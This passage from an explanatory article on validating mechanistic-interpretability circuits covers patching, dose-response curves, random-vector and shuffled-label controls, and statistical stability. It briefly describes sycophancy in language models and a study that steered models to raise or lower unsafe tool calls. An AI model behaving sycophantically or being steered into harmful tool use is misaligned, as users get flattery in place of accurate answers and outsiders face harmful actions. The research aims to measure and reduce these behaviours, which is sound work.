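The errors appear in the graph as components with arrows going out but none coming in, so a chain of causes can't be traced back past an error. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

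The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. They could still be the mediator, since suppressing the "familiar name" features would let them become active and change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and keeping features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

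### Suppressing a group of features

Several features in a graph often play the same role. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all have arrows to the same later features. The experimenters group such features by hand and suppress the whole group in one run. They then measure the total activation of every other group as a fraction of its original value.

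Their standard intervention multiplies every activation in the group by −1, which is twice the change that ablation makes. Some groups need a stronger intervention. Multiplying the "say _A" group, which is a single feature, by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. On the scale based on paired prompts, a factor of f is a dose of λ = 2f − 1 if the feature is inactive on the counterfactual prompt. Factors of 0, −1 and −5 are therefore doses of λ = −1, −3 and −11. Transcoder features never have negative activations, so the model never produces the last two doses on its own. For some of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the response had already stopped following a straight line by the time λ reached −3.

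Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large doses because suppressing a group affects only part of the mechanism, even when the group has the role they expect. That is plausible, but an effect that appears at −5 and not at −1 could also have a threshold. Runs at −2, −3 and −4 would help distinguish a steady decline from a jump.

The intervention covers a range of layers because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them. Within the range, the experimenters hold every MLP output at its clean value, except for the change in what the suppressed features write. MLP layers after the range recompute their outputs, but attention patterns keep their clean values throughout. This method, which the experimenters call constrained patching, prevents double counting. Otherwise, a change to a feature's output at layer 2 could carry through to layer 3, where the experimenters change that feature's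 output again.

With this design, a direct arrow is almost certain to pass its test. If the graph has an arrow from A to B, suppressing A lowers B's input by an amount that follows from fixed weights, and agreement is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where B reads. The effects further along are more informative. In a graph where A raises B, B raises C and C raises the answer, the useful test is whether C and the answer respond as predicted when A is suppressed.

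Constrained patching can also work like a freezing test. The "Analytics" group affects the answer mostly through groups at layer 13 and beyond. If the patched range includes those layers, their MLP outputs can't respond to the change, which is how Ameisen and colleagues explain the smaller effect of long ranges. Comparing a short range with a long one therefore gives some idea of how much of the effect passes through later MLP layers. The comparison is confounded, though, because a longer range also changes more of what the "Analytics" features write, and it freezes every MLP layer in the range instead of the proposed mediators alone.

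An addition problem shows how specific such interventions can be. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results are therefore better evidence that the paths are separate than for any account of what the model computes when one path is disrupted.

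### How well do predicted and observed effects match?

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each downstream feature changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the observed changes was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse. The graph is therefore a good guide to which pairs of features to test.

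The figure is less informative about the mechanism. It ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts an increase or a decrease. It compares the order of the effects instead of their size. It also appears to include pairs joined by a direct arrow, for which the method nearly guarantees agreement. A correlation limited to pairs with no direct arrow would test the chains more strictly.

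A second comparison covers the whole state of the model. The experimenters made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If this error is relative to the squared length of the original model's shift, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the early error comes from the direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and those in size became very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing rescaling caused the errors in size.

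This is a problem for mediation tests because the graph's predictions are most accurate immediately after the change, where direct arrows nearly guarantee agreement, and least accurate for long chains, which most need testing. The published examples also show the method at its best, since for each group the experimenters chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's logit most. They acknowledge that the graphs make much more detailed predictions than their experiments test. A sweep like the one in the "Dallas" table, with the layer range chosen in advance using other prompts, would test more of what an arrow implies.

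### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both a two-step path and a shortcut.

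Suppressing the "Dallas" group lowered the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected the "say a capital" group. The model then answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The experimenters had fixed the labels and groups before they measured these effects, which reduces the risk that they chose groups to fit the results.

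The researchers also changed the proposed mediator directly. They suppressed the "Texas" group of features and activated "California" features, which they had found by using the same prompt with Oakland as the city. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed larger doses.

These experiments cover two steps of a full mediation test. Suppressing "Dallas" shows that the upstream change affects the mediator. The swap shows that later parts of the model use the state's identity to choose a capital. The changed answer is the best evidence here, because agreement is forced only for direct arrows, not for the model's output. Together, the results make a two-step computation much more likely than memorisation alone.

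These experiments don't show how much of the effect of "Dallas" passes through "Texas". Suppose that suppressing "Dallas" lowers the logit of "Austin" by 6. If the experimenters held the "Texas" features at their clean values during the same suppression, the drop might shrink to 1.5, a mediated fraction of 75%, or only to 5, a fraction of 17%. In both cases, the ordinary experiment would show "Texas" and the logit of "Austin" falling, as observed. Experimenters could use the graph to predict the mediated fraction, which would be 75% with the influence scores in the earlier example.

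A low fraction in such a test could mean that the shortcut carries most of the effect. It could also mean that features outside the group, or the part of the activation that the transcoder misses, carry information about Texas and can still respond. Freezing the whole MLP output at the relevant layers and tokens would help separate these explanations, since that output includes the part the transcoder misses. None of these figures would include effects that work by changing attention patterns, because those patterns stay fixed throughout.

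The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### Tracing grammatical number

Subject-verb agreement is a useful test for features because the correct verb form depends on one property of one word, the subject's grammatical number. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces this property through Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders trained for the study. These cover the outputs of attention and MLP layers, as well as the queries, keys and values of individual heads. Features of queries and keys can explain why a head attends to particular tokens, whereas attribution graphs take attention patterns as given.

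One mediation analysis of subject-verb agreement treats the prompt as the cause, features as intermediate variables and the probabilities of the next token as the effect. It summarises those probabilities as an approximate likelihood that the model will produce a singular or a plural verb. Under this approach, a feature's meaning depends on its place in the causal chain, not only on which words activate it. Pythia-70M has more features that are active on plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered, so a researcher who labelled features by the text that activates them would include many that have no effect on agreement.

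The proposed chain runs from "plural noun" features through "plural subject" features to features that promote a plural verb such as "are" or "have". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. When they added them to singular subjects, it produced plural verbs. The corresponding singular features were less effective. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

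They infer from this asymmetry that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. A linguist would call this a privative code, whereas a binary code has a separate mark for each value. If they are right, the two prompts in a pair are not mirror images at the level of features, contrary to the usual intuition. Changing "men" to "man" would mainly remove plural features, so an experimenter who tested only "singular" features could wrongly conclude that number has little effect on the verb.

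The autoencoder could also produce this asymmetry. If it represents "plural" with one strong feature but spreads "singular" over several weak ones, changing any one singular feature would have less effect, even in a model that marks both. Suppressing all candidate singular features together, at a dose matched to the plural features, would test this explanation.

### When several features carry the same content

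One idea is often spread over several features, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, argue that splitting makes ablating single features misleading. They looked for features that distinguish a model's default assistant from the characters it plays, mainly in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They say ablating one feature can produce a false negative because other features may carry the same content, and because the same information may be present at several tokens, so that the model recovers at one position what it lost at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they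 knew it was tied to, but they give no numbers for this.

The argument is sound, but a false negative can arise in two ways. Suppose that three features each add 1 to a logit difference of 2.5. Ablating one leaves 1.5, so the answer stays the same, and an experimenter who recorded only the answer would miss the drop in the logit difference. If instead any one of the three features is enough to keep the logit difference at 2.5, as in an OR structure, ablating one changes neither the answer nor the logit difference. Danilov and colleagues judged effects from generated text, so some of their false negatives may come from using a coarse measure. A finer measure would detect those effects, but detecting the effect of redundant features requires suppressing them together.

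Splitting can also divide a concept by context instead of duplicating it. If one feature is active on a third of the prompts and two others cover the rest, ablating the first may have its full effect on that third and no effect on the other prompts. A reader who sees only the average could conclude that the feature has a weak effect on every prompt, when it has a strong effect on a third of them. Reporting the effect separately for prompts where the feature is active avoids this mistake.

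Tokens don't always carry redundant information, either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words are active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", intervening on one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. For this behaviour, intervening on every token at once would have hidden where the information was.

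Instead of ablation, Danilov and colleagues use steering in both directions. They add

2 × (the feature's highest activation) × (the feature's direction)

to the residual stream at every token, and subtract the same amount in a separate run. A large push can produce a behaviour even when other features also carry it. But this answers a different question. It shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, which doesn't establish that the model relies on the feature when nobody is pushing. Large pushes can also have consistent effects without representing anything. When they applied the same test to 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of them changed the text consistently enough to pass. Most of those effects had no clear theme across different kinds of prompt, and none resembled the assistant-related effects on which the study's main claims depend.

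For 15 features, they also used doses of a quarter and a half of a typical peak activation and measured the effect inside the model. They defined a direction from the assistant's average activation to the characters' average activation, then recorded how far each push moved later layers along it. A push that already points partly in that direction will move later layers along it even if no later component responds, similar to the forced agreement of direct arrows. They estimated this automatic part from 40 random features and subtracted it.

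Eleven of these were storytelling features whose suppression had made the text sound more like the assistant. At both doses, suppressing each of them moved the model towards the assistant and amplifying it moved the model towards the characters, as expected. The gap between the two effects, after the subtraction, was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among random features. These figures come from the layer where each feature's gap was largest, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer. The other four were assistant features whose suppression had made the text more like a story. Their effects were weaker and less consistent, and amplifying one of them moved the model towards the characters instead of the assistant.

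## How do you tell a circuit's effect from damage or noise?

If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head may carry the answer, or the patch may have damaged the model by putting it in a state that it never normally reaches. The size of the drop may also depend on which prompts the experimenter happened to choose. Running more prompts reduces this noise, but it can't remove damage that occurs on every prompt.

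### Activations that no prompt produces

A patched value can be normal on its own but abnormal in combination with the model's other activations. Suppose components u and d always have the same value, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later neuron computes max(0, u − d), which is therefore 0 on every prompt. If d alone is patched to its counterfactual value on the clean prompt, the neuron's activation becomes 1, and whatever it writes can change the output. That change is a real effect in the patched model, but it comes from a neuron that plays no part in the intact model's behaviour.

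Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed that common interventions often move activations away from the values a model produces naturally. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect the behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways like the neuron above. Unusual activations are therefore a warning sign but not proof of damage. Recording the later components during the patched run can show whether their values fall outside the range they cover on ordinary prompts.

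Extreme doses can also make a test uninformative. Suppose two rival accounts of a small network predict outputs of tanh(h) and tanh(2h), which both level off at 1. At h = 0.5 they predict 0.46 and 0.76, so an experiment can distinguish them. At h = 5 both predict 1.00 to two decimal places, so both accounts pass. Extreme values outside a proposed circuit may instead disrupt the network so much that every account fails.

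### Dormant routes

The risk is greatest when experimenters patch one direction within an activation instead of all of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can produce the expected change in behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. In an example like theirs, an activation has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third number carries the signal. The first contains the same information, but later layers ignore it. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts.

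The experimenter patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with only the chosen direction swapped | ½ | −½ | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with everything except that direction swapped | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the chosen direction reproduces the counterfactual output, although h₃ hasn't changed. The information in h₁ determines how far the swap moves the activation, and the resulting change in h₂ changes the output. Swapping everything else leaves the output at 1, which seems to confirm that the direction carries the whole signal. Mean ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Replacing the direction's component with its average over the two prompts gives y = ½ on both, as if the ablation had removed the signal. The problem is visible in h₂, which the swap sets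 to −½, a value that no prompt produces.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept, and that the illusions it reported in practice came from its methods for training and evaluating the directions. The dispute is about how to define such cases and how common they are, so a dormant route is still worth checking for.

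Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They used a trained search to find one direction in the 256-number value output of head 13.7 that carries the subject's grammatical number. Swapping this direction between singular and plural sentences moved the model's preference 71% of the way to the other sentence's, compared with 68% for swapping the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect, and mean ablation gave the same pattern.

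Both a genuine one-dimensional channel and the toy example above would produce these results. To distinguish them, an experimenter could check whether the swap changes later neurons by about as much as a real change from "key" to "keys" does. Yao and colleagues had already identified eight later neurons that help choose the verb form, so this check would be easy to run. Patching a whole component avoids the problem in the table because the component then has a value that some prompt produces, though that value can still conflict with the values of other components.

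### Random directions of the same length

If adding any vector of the same length would change the behaviour, the effect isn't evidence about the chosen vector's direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to two models to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). To test whether the direction mattered, they also added ten random vectors of the same length. They measured the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the other answer.

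On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered the outcome by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between vectors. The three role vectors for critical characters had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. On Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered the outcome by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the effects of the critical role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. A vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy did no better than the critical role vectors when compared with random vectors on Qwen.

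All three critical roles had statistically significant effects on both models in every test run, even after correction for testing several vectors. The significance tests compared steered models with unsteered ones, so they show that the effects are unlikely to be noise. Comparison with random vectors tests whether the particular direction matters, and on Qwen the result is unclear. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may be a general sensitivity to disturbance.

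Ten random vectors are also too few for a firm answer. A role vector that is no different from a random one still has a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest effect. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 random vectors.

### Shuffled labels

A random direction can be too weak a control. An activation may have thousands of dimensions, but a model's natural activations vary mostly along a small number of them. A random direction points mainly into the remaining dimensions, and later layers may hardly respond to changes there. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the examples and repeat the procedure that found the original direction. The resulting vector is a combination of real activations, so it is more likely to point along dimensions the model uses.

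In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used both controls in a study of unsafe tool use, where a language model proposes calls to outside software that would carry out a harmful request. They weighted the activations from each prompt by how often the model had responded unsafely, and summed them into a direction. They also mapped directions from smaller models into larger ones. In the larger models, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, the mapped direction raised the rate by 27.50 points, so it appears to clearly beat the random control.

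The direction with shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.50 points, more than the real direction's 27.50. Beating random directions therefore wasn't enough to establish that the real direction's effect came from information about unsafe behaviour. The labels may still have been useful, because a shuffled set can resemble the real one by chance. Running many shuffles would show where the real direction's effect falls among theirs.

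The same reasoning applies to groups of heads, where matched sets are a fairer control than random sets. The study of the astronomy model showed that frozen components also need their own controls.

### Changing everything outside the circuit

If a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, changing the rest of the model should have little effect on that behaviour while the circuit stays intact. Yao and colleagues reduced the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and head 13.7. They measured the agreement gap, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The gap was 3.48 in the intact model, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages lowered it to 0.76.

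They then left the circuit alone and gave the surrounding MLP neurons their activations from other sentences.

| Source of the replacement activations | Agreement gap |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 3.48 |
| Sentences whose subject has the same number | 3.68 |
| Sentences whose subject has the other number | 3.54 |

Comparing both kinds of source helps distinguish damage from information. Any general disturbance should affect the last two rows similarly, while information about grammatical number should make them differ. They differ by 0.14, whereas changing the subject itself moves the gap by 6.96, from 3.48 to −3.48, so the replaced neurons contribute about 2% of the full effect when the circuit is intact.

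However, the test covers only part of the model. It replaced MLP neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and layers 14 and 15 at the final token. The first MLP layer (layer 0) and the other attention heads kept their own activations. Yao and colleagues excluded layer 0 because averaging its output at the subject raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while doing the same to layer 5 left the loss almost unchanged. They suggest that layer 0 constructs the information about grammatical number that the circuit then transports. The large increase in loss is consistent with that role, but also with general damage. Replacing the layer's output with its output for a different noun of the same number would help to separate the two. The test also misses any component that matters only once the circuit has failed.

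### Unrelated tasks

General damage should also affect tasks that don't depend on the circuit. A change in one behaviour is therefore better evidence for a specific mechanism if the model's other abilities remain intact. For example, a vector that reduces sycophancy might make a model disagree with everything. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to assess. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, the model still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases.

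A test of sixteen questions can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate loss. Even if the true error rate were 17%, a model would get all 16 right about one time in twenty. An AI reviewer also graded the answers after the fact and wasn't blind to which vector had produced each one. The random vector in this check had ten times the coefficient of the Skeptic and Judge vectors and produced repetitive non-answers, so it wasn't a fair control. Controls on unrelated tasks need to use the same dose as the intervention under study.

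The unrelated task should also be similar to the circuit's task in difficulty and format. Choosing "is" over "are" takes one token, whereas solving an arithmetic problem may take fifty, so a slight disturbance can ruin the arithmetic and leave the verb choice intact. If the unrelated task is easier than the circuit's task, unchanged performance on it is only weak evidence that the intervention is specific to the circuit's task.

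### A rule for admissible doses

A damage limit set in advance stops the experimenter from choosing a dose because its result looks good. Bonás and colleagues tried doses of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction, on prompts that they didn't use for the final results. A dose was admissible if it met two conditions:

- Accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks fell by no more than five percentage points.
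- Four kinds of failure each became at most five points more common. These were malformed output, truncated output, tool calls that software couldn't read, and excessive repetition or unprintable text.

From the admissible doses, they chose the smallest one whose improvement was within one standard error of the largest. Suppose doses of 2, 4 and 8 improve the behaviour by 11, 12 and 15 points, with a standard error of 2 points, but the dose of 8 also lowers accuracy by nine points. The rule excludes the dose of 8 for the lost accuracy, takes 12 points as the largest improvement, and selects the dose of 2 because 11 is within 2 points of 12. This avoids using a larger dose for a gain that may be noise.

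The accuracy check used 86 tasks, so each task was worth 1.2 points. An intervention could add at most four errors and stay within the limit. On 914 separate tasks, the selected interventions changed accuracy by between −2.84 and +1.20 points, which was also within the limit. All of these tasks were in English, although the study steered models in several languages.

In a circuit test, marking the doses outside the limit on the dose-response curve is more useful than deleting them. Earlier, a logistic curve fitted past a collapse in the outputs produced a spurious shift in the midpoint. An experimenter can fit the curve to the admissible doses only, show the others separately, and report the accuracy at each dose. Even an admissible dose may activate a dormant pathway that changes the behaviour under study while the model still solves ordinary tasks well.

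### How much effects vary between prompts

A result may also not hold on other prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much causal effects vary across prompts within a task. They patched every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half the mean effect. When they used EAP, the fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

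A connection's average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies so much between prompts that the average describes individual prompts poorly. For example, if the mean effect is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, or 5% of the mean.

Choosing which connections belong to a circuit is less stable, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the original dataset with replacement (a bootstrap) and ran circuit discovery on each sample. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

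Such an overlap can arise even when every score is accurate. Suppose that ten connections are well above the cut-off and 20 lie almost exactly on it, so that each of the 20 has an even chance of inclusion. Two runs will typically contain 20 connections each and share 15, including all ten strong ones, for a Jaccard index of 15/25, or 0.6. Méloux and colleagues make the related point that counting all connections equally may hide a stable core.

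Some of the unstable circuits also explained the model poorly. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for IOI had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one connection in a three-connection circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.5. Instability is a serious problem for automated discovery, but weaker evidence against a circuit that researchers have tested by several methods.

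Fresh datasets gave a much higher average index (0.790) than bootstrap resampling did. This is puzzling because, for a simple average, resampling a dataset should produce about the same spread as drawing a new one of the same size. The difference might come from the size or make-up of the datasets, or from the selection step.

When Méloux and colleagues created counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the token representations, the connections selected for the circuits also depended on the amount of noise. Some of this variation is probably a real causal difference rather than sampling error, since interactions grow as the original and counterfactual inputs become less similar.

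They recommend reporting stability over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for the Jaccard index. Shi and colleagues had introduced formal hypothesis tests in 2024 for whether a circuit is faithful to the model. Those tests take the circuit as fixed, so they don't measure whether the discovery procedure would find it again. If a researcher has already specified the components, as in a mediation test of 8.6 and 9.9, uncertainty about effect sizes matters more than overlap between circuits.

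### Pairing and resampling

Two conditions are easier to compare on the same prompts because differences between prompts cancel out. If the logit difference ranges from 1 to 6 across sentences but freezing a head lowers it by about 0.3 on each one, the paired differences show the effect clearly, while a comparison of two separate sets of sentences might miss it.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one independent observation. In their main comparisons, Bonás and colleagues collected 800 responses per condition from only 40 scenarios, which belonged to 19 families of related requests. Each scenario appeared in five languages, and the model answered it four times in each. The researchers therefore resampled whole families, keeping all the translations and repeated answers together.

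Treating repeated answers as new observations can make a result look much more precise than it is. In Llama-3.1-8B, one direction raised the rate of unsafe calls by 19.67 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.50 to 34.53. If the 788 usable pairs of responses had been independent, the interval would have extended at most about 7 points on either side of the estimate, whatever the responses were. It would have been about half as wide, or narrower.

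When a thousand IOI sentences are built from 15 templates and the effect depends on the wording, resampling individual sentences understates the uncertainty about new wordings. Resampling whole templates accounts for this, although 15 templates still provide limited information. If the same names recur across sentences, the resampling may also need to group sentences by name.

### Many components and many doses

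Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at five doses gives 720 results. If none of the heads had any effect, about 36 of these would still reach the usual 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.05/720, or about 0.00007. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/720, the next with 0.05/719, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold.

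Bonás and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to 18 comparisons. One direction lowered Ministral-3-8B's rate of unsafe calls by 5.62 points, with an uncorrected interval from −10.09 to −0.81. The corrected interval, from −11.63 to 0.00, no longer excluded zero.

The number of tests should include the components and doses that an experimenter tried and discarded. Experimenters can often reduce that number, because the five doses for one head address the same scientific question. Testing one slope per head lowers the count from 720 to 144. Experimenters can also search on one set of prompts and test only the selected heads on another.

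### Checking results while an experiment runs

Experimenters often look at the results after a few hundred prompts and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19% instead of 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with anytime-valid intervals, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at all looks simultaneously.

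The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any outcome between 0 and 1. For a number of prompts n fixed in advance, the interval extends on each side of the average by

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted error rate. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is 0.030. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee replaces δ at the nth prompt with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller rates add up to δ over all n. The interval then extends by 0.070, so the freedom to stop at any time makes it more than twice as wide.

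A second version adapts to how much the data vary. For each possible value of the true average, you start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet repeatedly that the value is wrong. If the value is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval excludes every value for which the stake has reached 20. When the outcomes are similar across prompts, the stakes against wrong values grow quickly and the interval shrinks.

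Asiaee applied the Hoeffding and betting versions to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Recovery was the share of the clean logit difference that returned when the circuit was restored in a counterfactual run. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended only about 0.005. The betting version needed 357 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit's recovery was at least 0.95, but the Hoeffding version couldn't establish this with 2,000.

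These intervals measure recovery precisely, but they don't make recovery a better test of the circuit. A circuit of three name movers recovered 0.964, almost as much as the larger circuits. The name movers' clean outputs already include the earlier heads' contributions, so the high recovery is little evidence of how those heads help produce the answer.

The result also applies only to the dose tested. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions that kept some of its 512 hidden units. Each trial replaced the values of randomly chosen retained units with their values from another image. One simplified version, which kept 256 units, agreed with the original on 98.4% of trials when each retained unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 55.9%.

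### Ratios with a small denominator

Many measures in circuit research, including recovery and the mediated fraction, divide by a total effect, so they become unstable when that total is close to zero. If the mediated effect is 0.08 and the total is 0.10, the fraction is 80%. But if each figure could be off by 0.05, the fraction could be anywhere from 20% to 260%. For this reason, one analysis by Yao and colleagues omits the earliest training checkpoints, when the model had no preference yet for the correct verb.

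Averaging the ratios from separate prompts can make the problem worse. Suppose the mediated and total effects are 2 and 4 on each of two prompts, and 0.5 and 0.1 on a third. The three ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 5, which average 2. Dividing the summed mediated effects by the summed total effects gives 4.5/8.1, or 0.56, because this method gives very little weight to a prompt with almost no total effect. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter can resample the prompts and recalculate the ratio of the sums each time.

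Asiaee limits each recovery ratio to the range from 0 to 1, which the statistical method requires. This prevents one prompt from dominating the average, but it changes the quantity being estimated. If recovery is 0.9 on half the prompts and 1.1 on the other half, the average is 1.0 before limiting and 0.95 after.

### Ten simulated worlds or fifty

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, shows how easily noise in a small experiment can look like a wrong answer. Xun trained small transformers on simulated worlds in which a hidden cause makes X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raises Y. The model read four records from a world and predicted Y after an intervention that set X. It passed if its predictions rose with X by more than a minimum amount.

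The main experiment compared models that had read different kinds of records. Each record contains random variation, so even a method that fits the records perfectly sometimes gets the direction wrong. In simulations, this happened in 26% of worlds. Averaging the predictions over eight independent sets of records reduced the rate to 9%. With this averaging, noise alone would be expected to produce the wrong direction in between four and five of 50 worlds.

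| Records available to the model | Correct direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are consistent with noise, but the 29 and 19 are far more than noise would produce. All models were tested on the same worlds, so we can compare the first two rows world by world. In 14 worlds only the model with mixed records was correct, and in three only the model with observations was. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

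Ten worlds would have given much weaker evidence, because a high proportion of reversals in so small a sample can be noise. With the original 26% error rate, a perfect method would reverse the direction in five or more of ten worlds about 9% of the time, but in 25 or more of 50 worlds less than 0.1% of the time.

Xun doubled the number of intervention records for the mixed model, got the correct direction in four of eight worlds, and concludes that a larger dose doesn't remove the influence of the observations. But four out of eight is compatible with a true success rate from 16% to 84%, so we can't rule out a substantial improvement. Removing the observations gave seven correct out of nine, which is also too few for a clear comparison with four out of eight. The evidence that observations interfere comes mainly from the 50-world comparison.

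A second dose result depends on the outcome measure. As the share of interventional examples in training rose from zero to 100%, the size of the predicted effect grew from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign stayed wrong. A plot of the size alone would have shown a clean dose-response curve and could have led someone to conclude that the model was learning the causal effect. Activation patching traced the influence of the observations to their positions in the middle layers. This narrows down where the interference occurs but is much less specific than a circuit, which would identify the components and the order in which they act.

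## What do these tests rule out that single-component ablation cannot?

Several mechanisms can explain the same ablation effect, even when the effect is precisely measured and is not caused by general damage to the network. Dose-response and mediation tests can rule out some of them. Passing a test is stronger evidence for a proposed mechanism if the other mechanisms would have failed it.

### Four mechanisms with the same ablation result

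In this invented example, an upstream component u and a downstream component d are both 1 on the clean prompt, and the outcome y is 2. An experimenter ablates u by setting it to 0.

| Mechanism | Rule | Loss from ablating u | y at u = 0.5 | Loss from ablating u with d frozen at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | d = u; y = 2d | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bystander | d = u; y = 2u | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold | d = 1 if u > 0.5, otherwise 0; y = 2d | 2 | 0 | 0 |
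| Joint requirement | d = u; y = 2ud | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the relay, u affects the outcome only through d. The bystander changes whenever u does, but it affects nothing downstream. In the threshold case, d carries the whole effect but switches off abruptly. In the joint requirement, the outcome needs both components at once.

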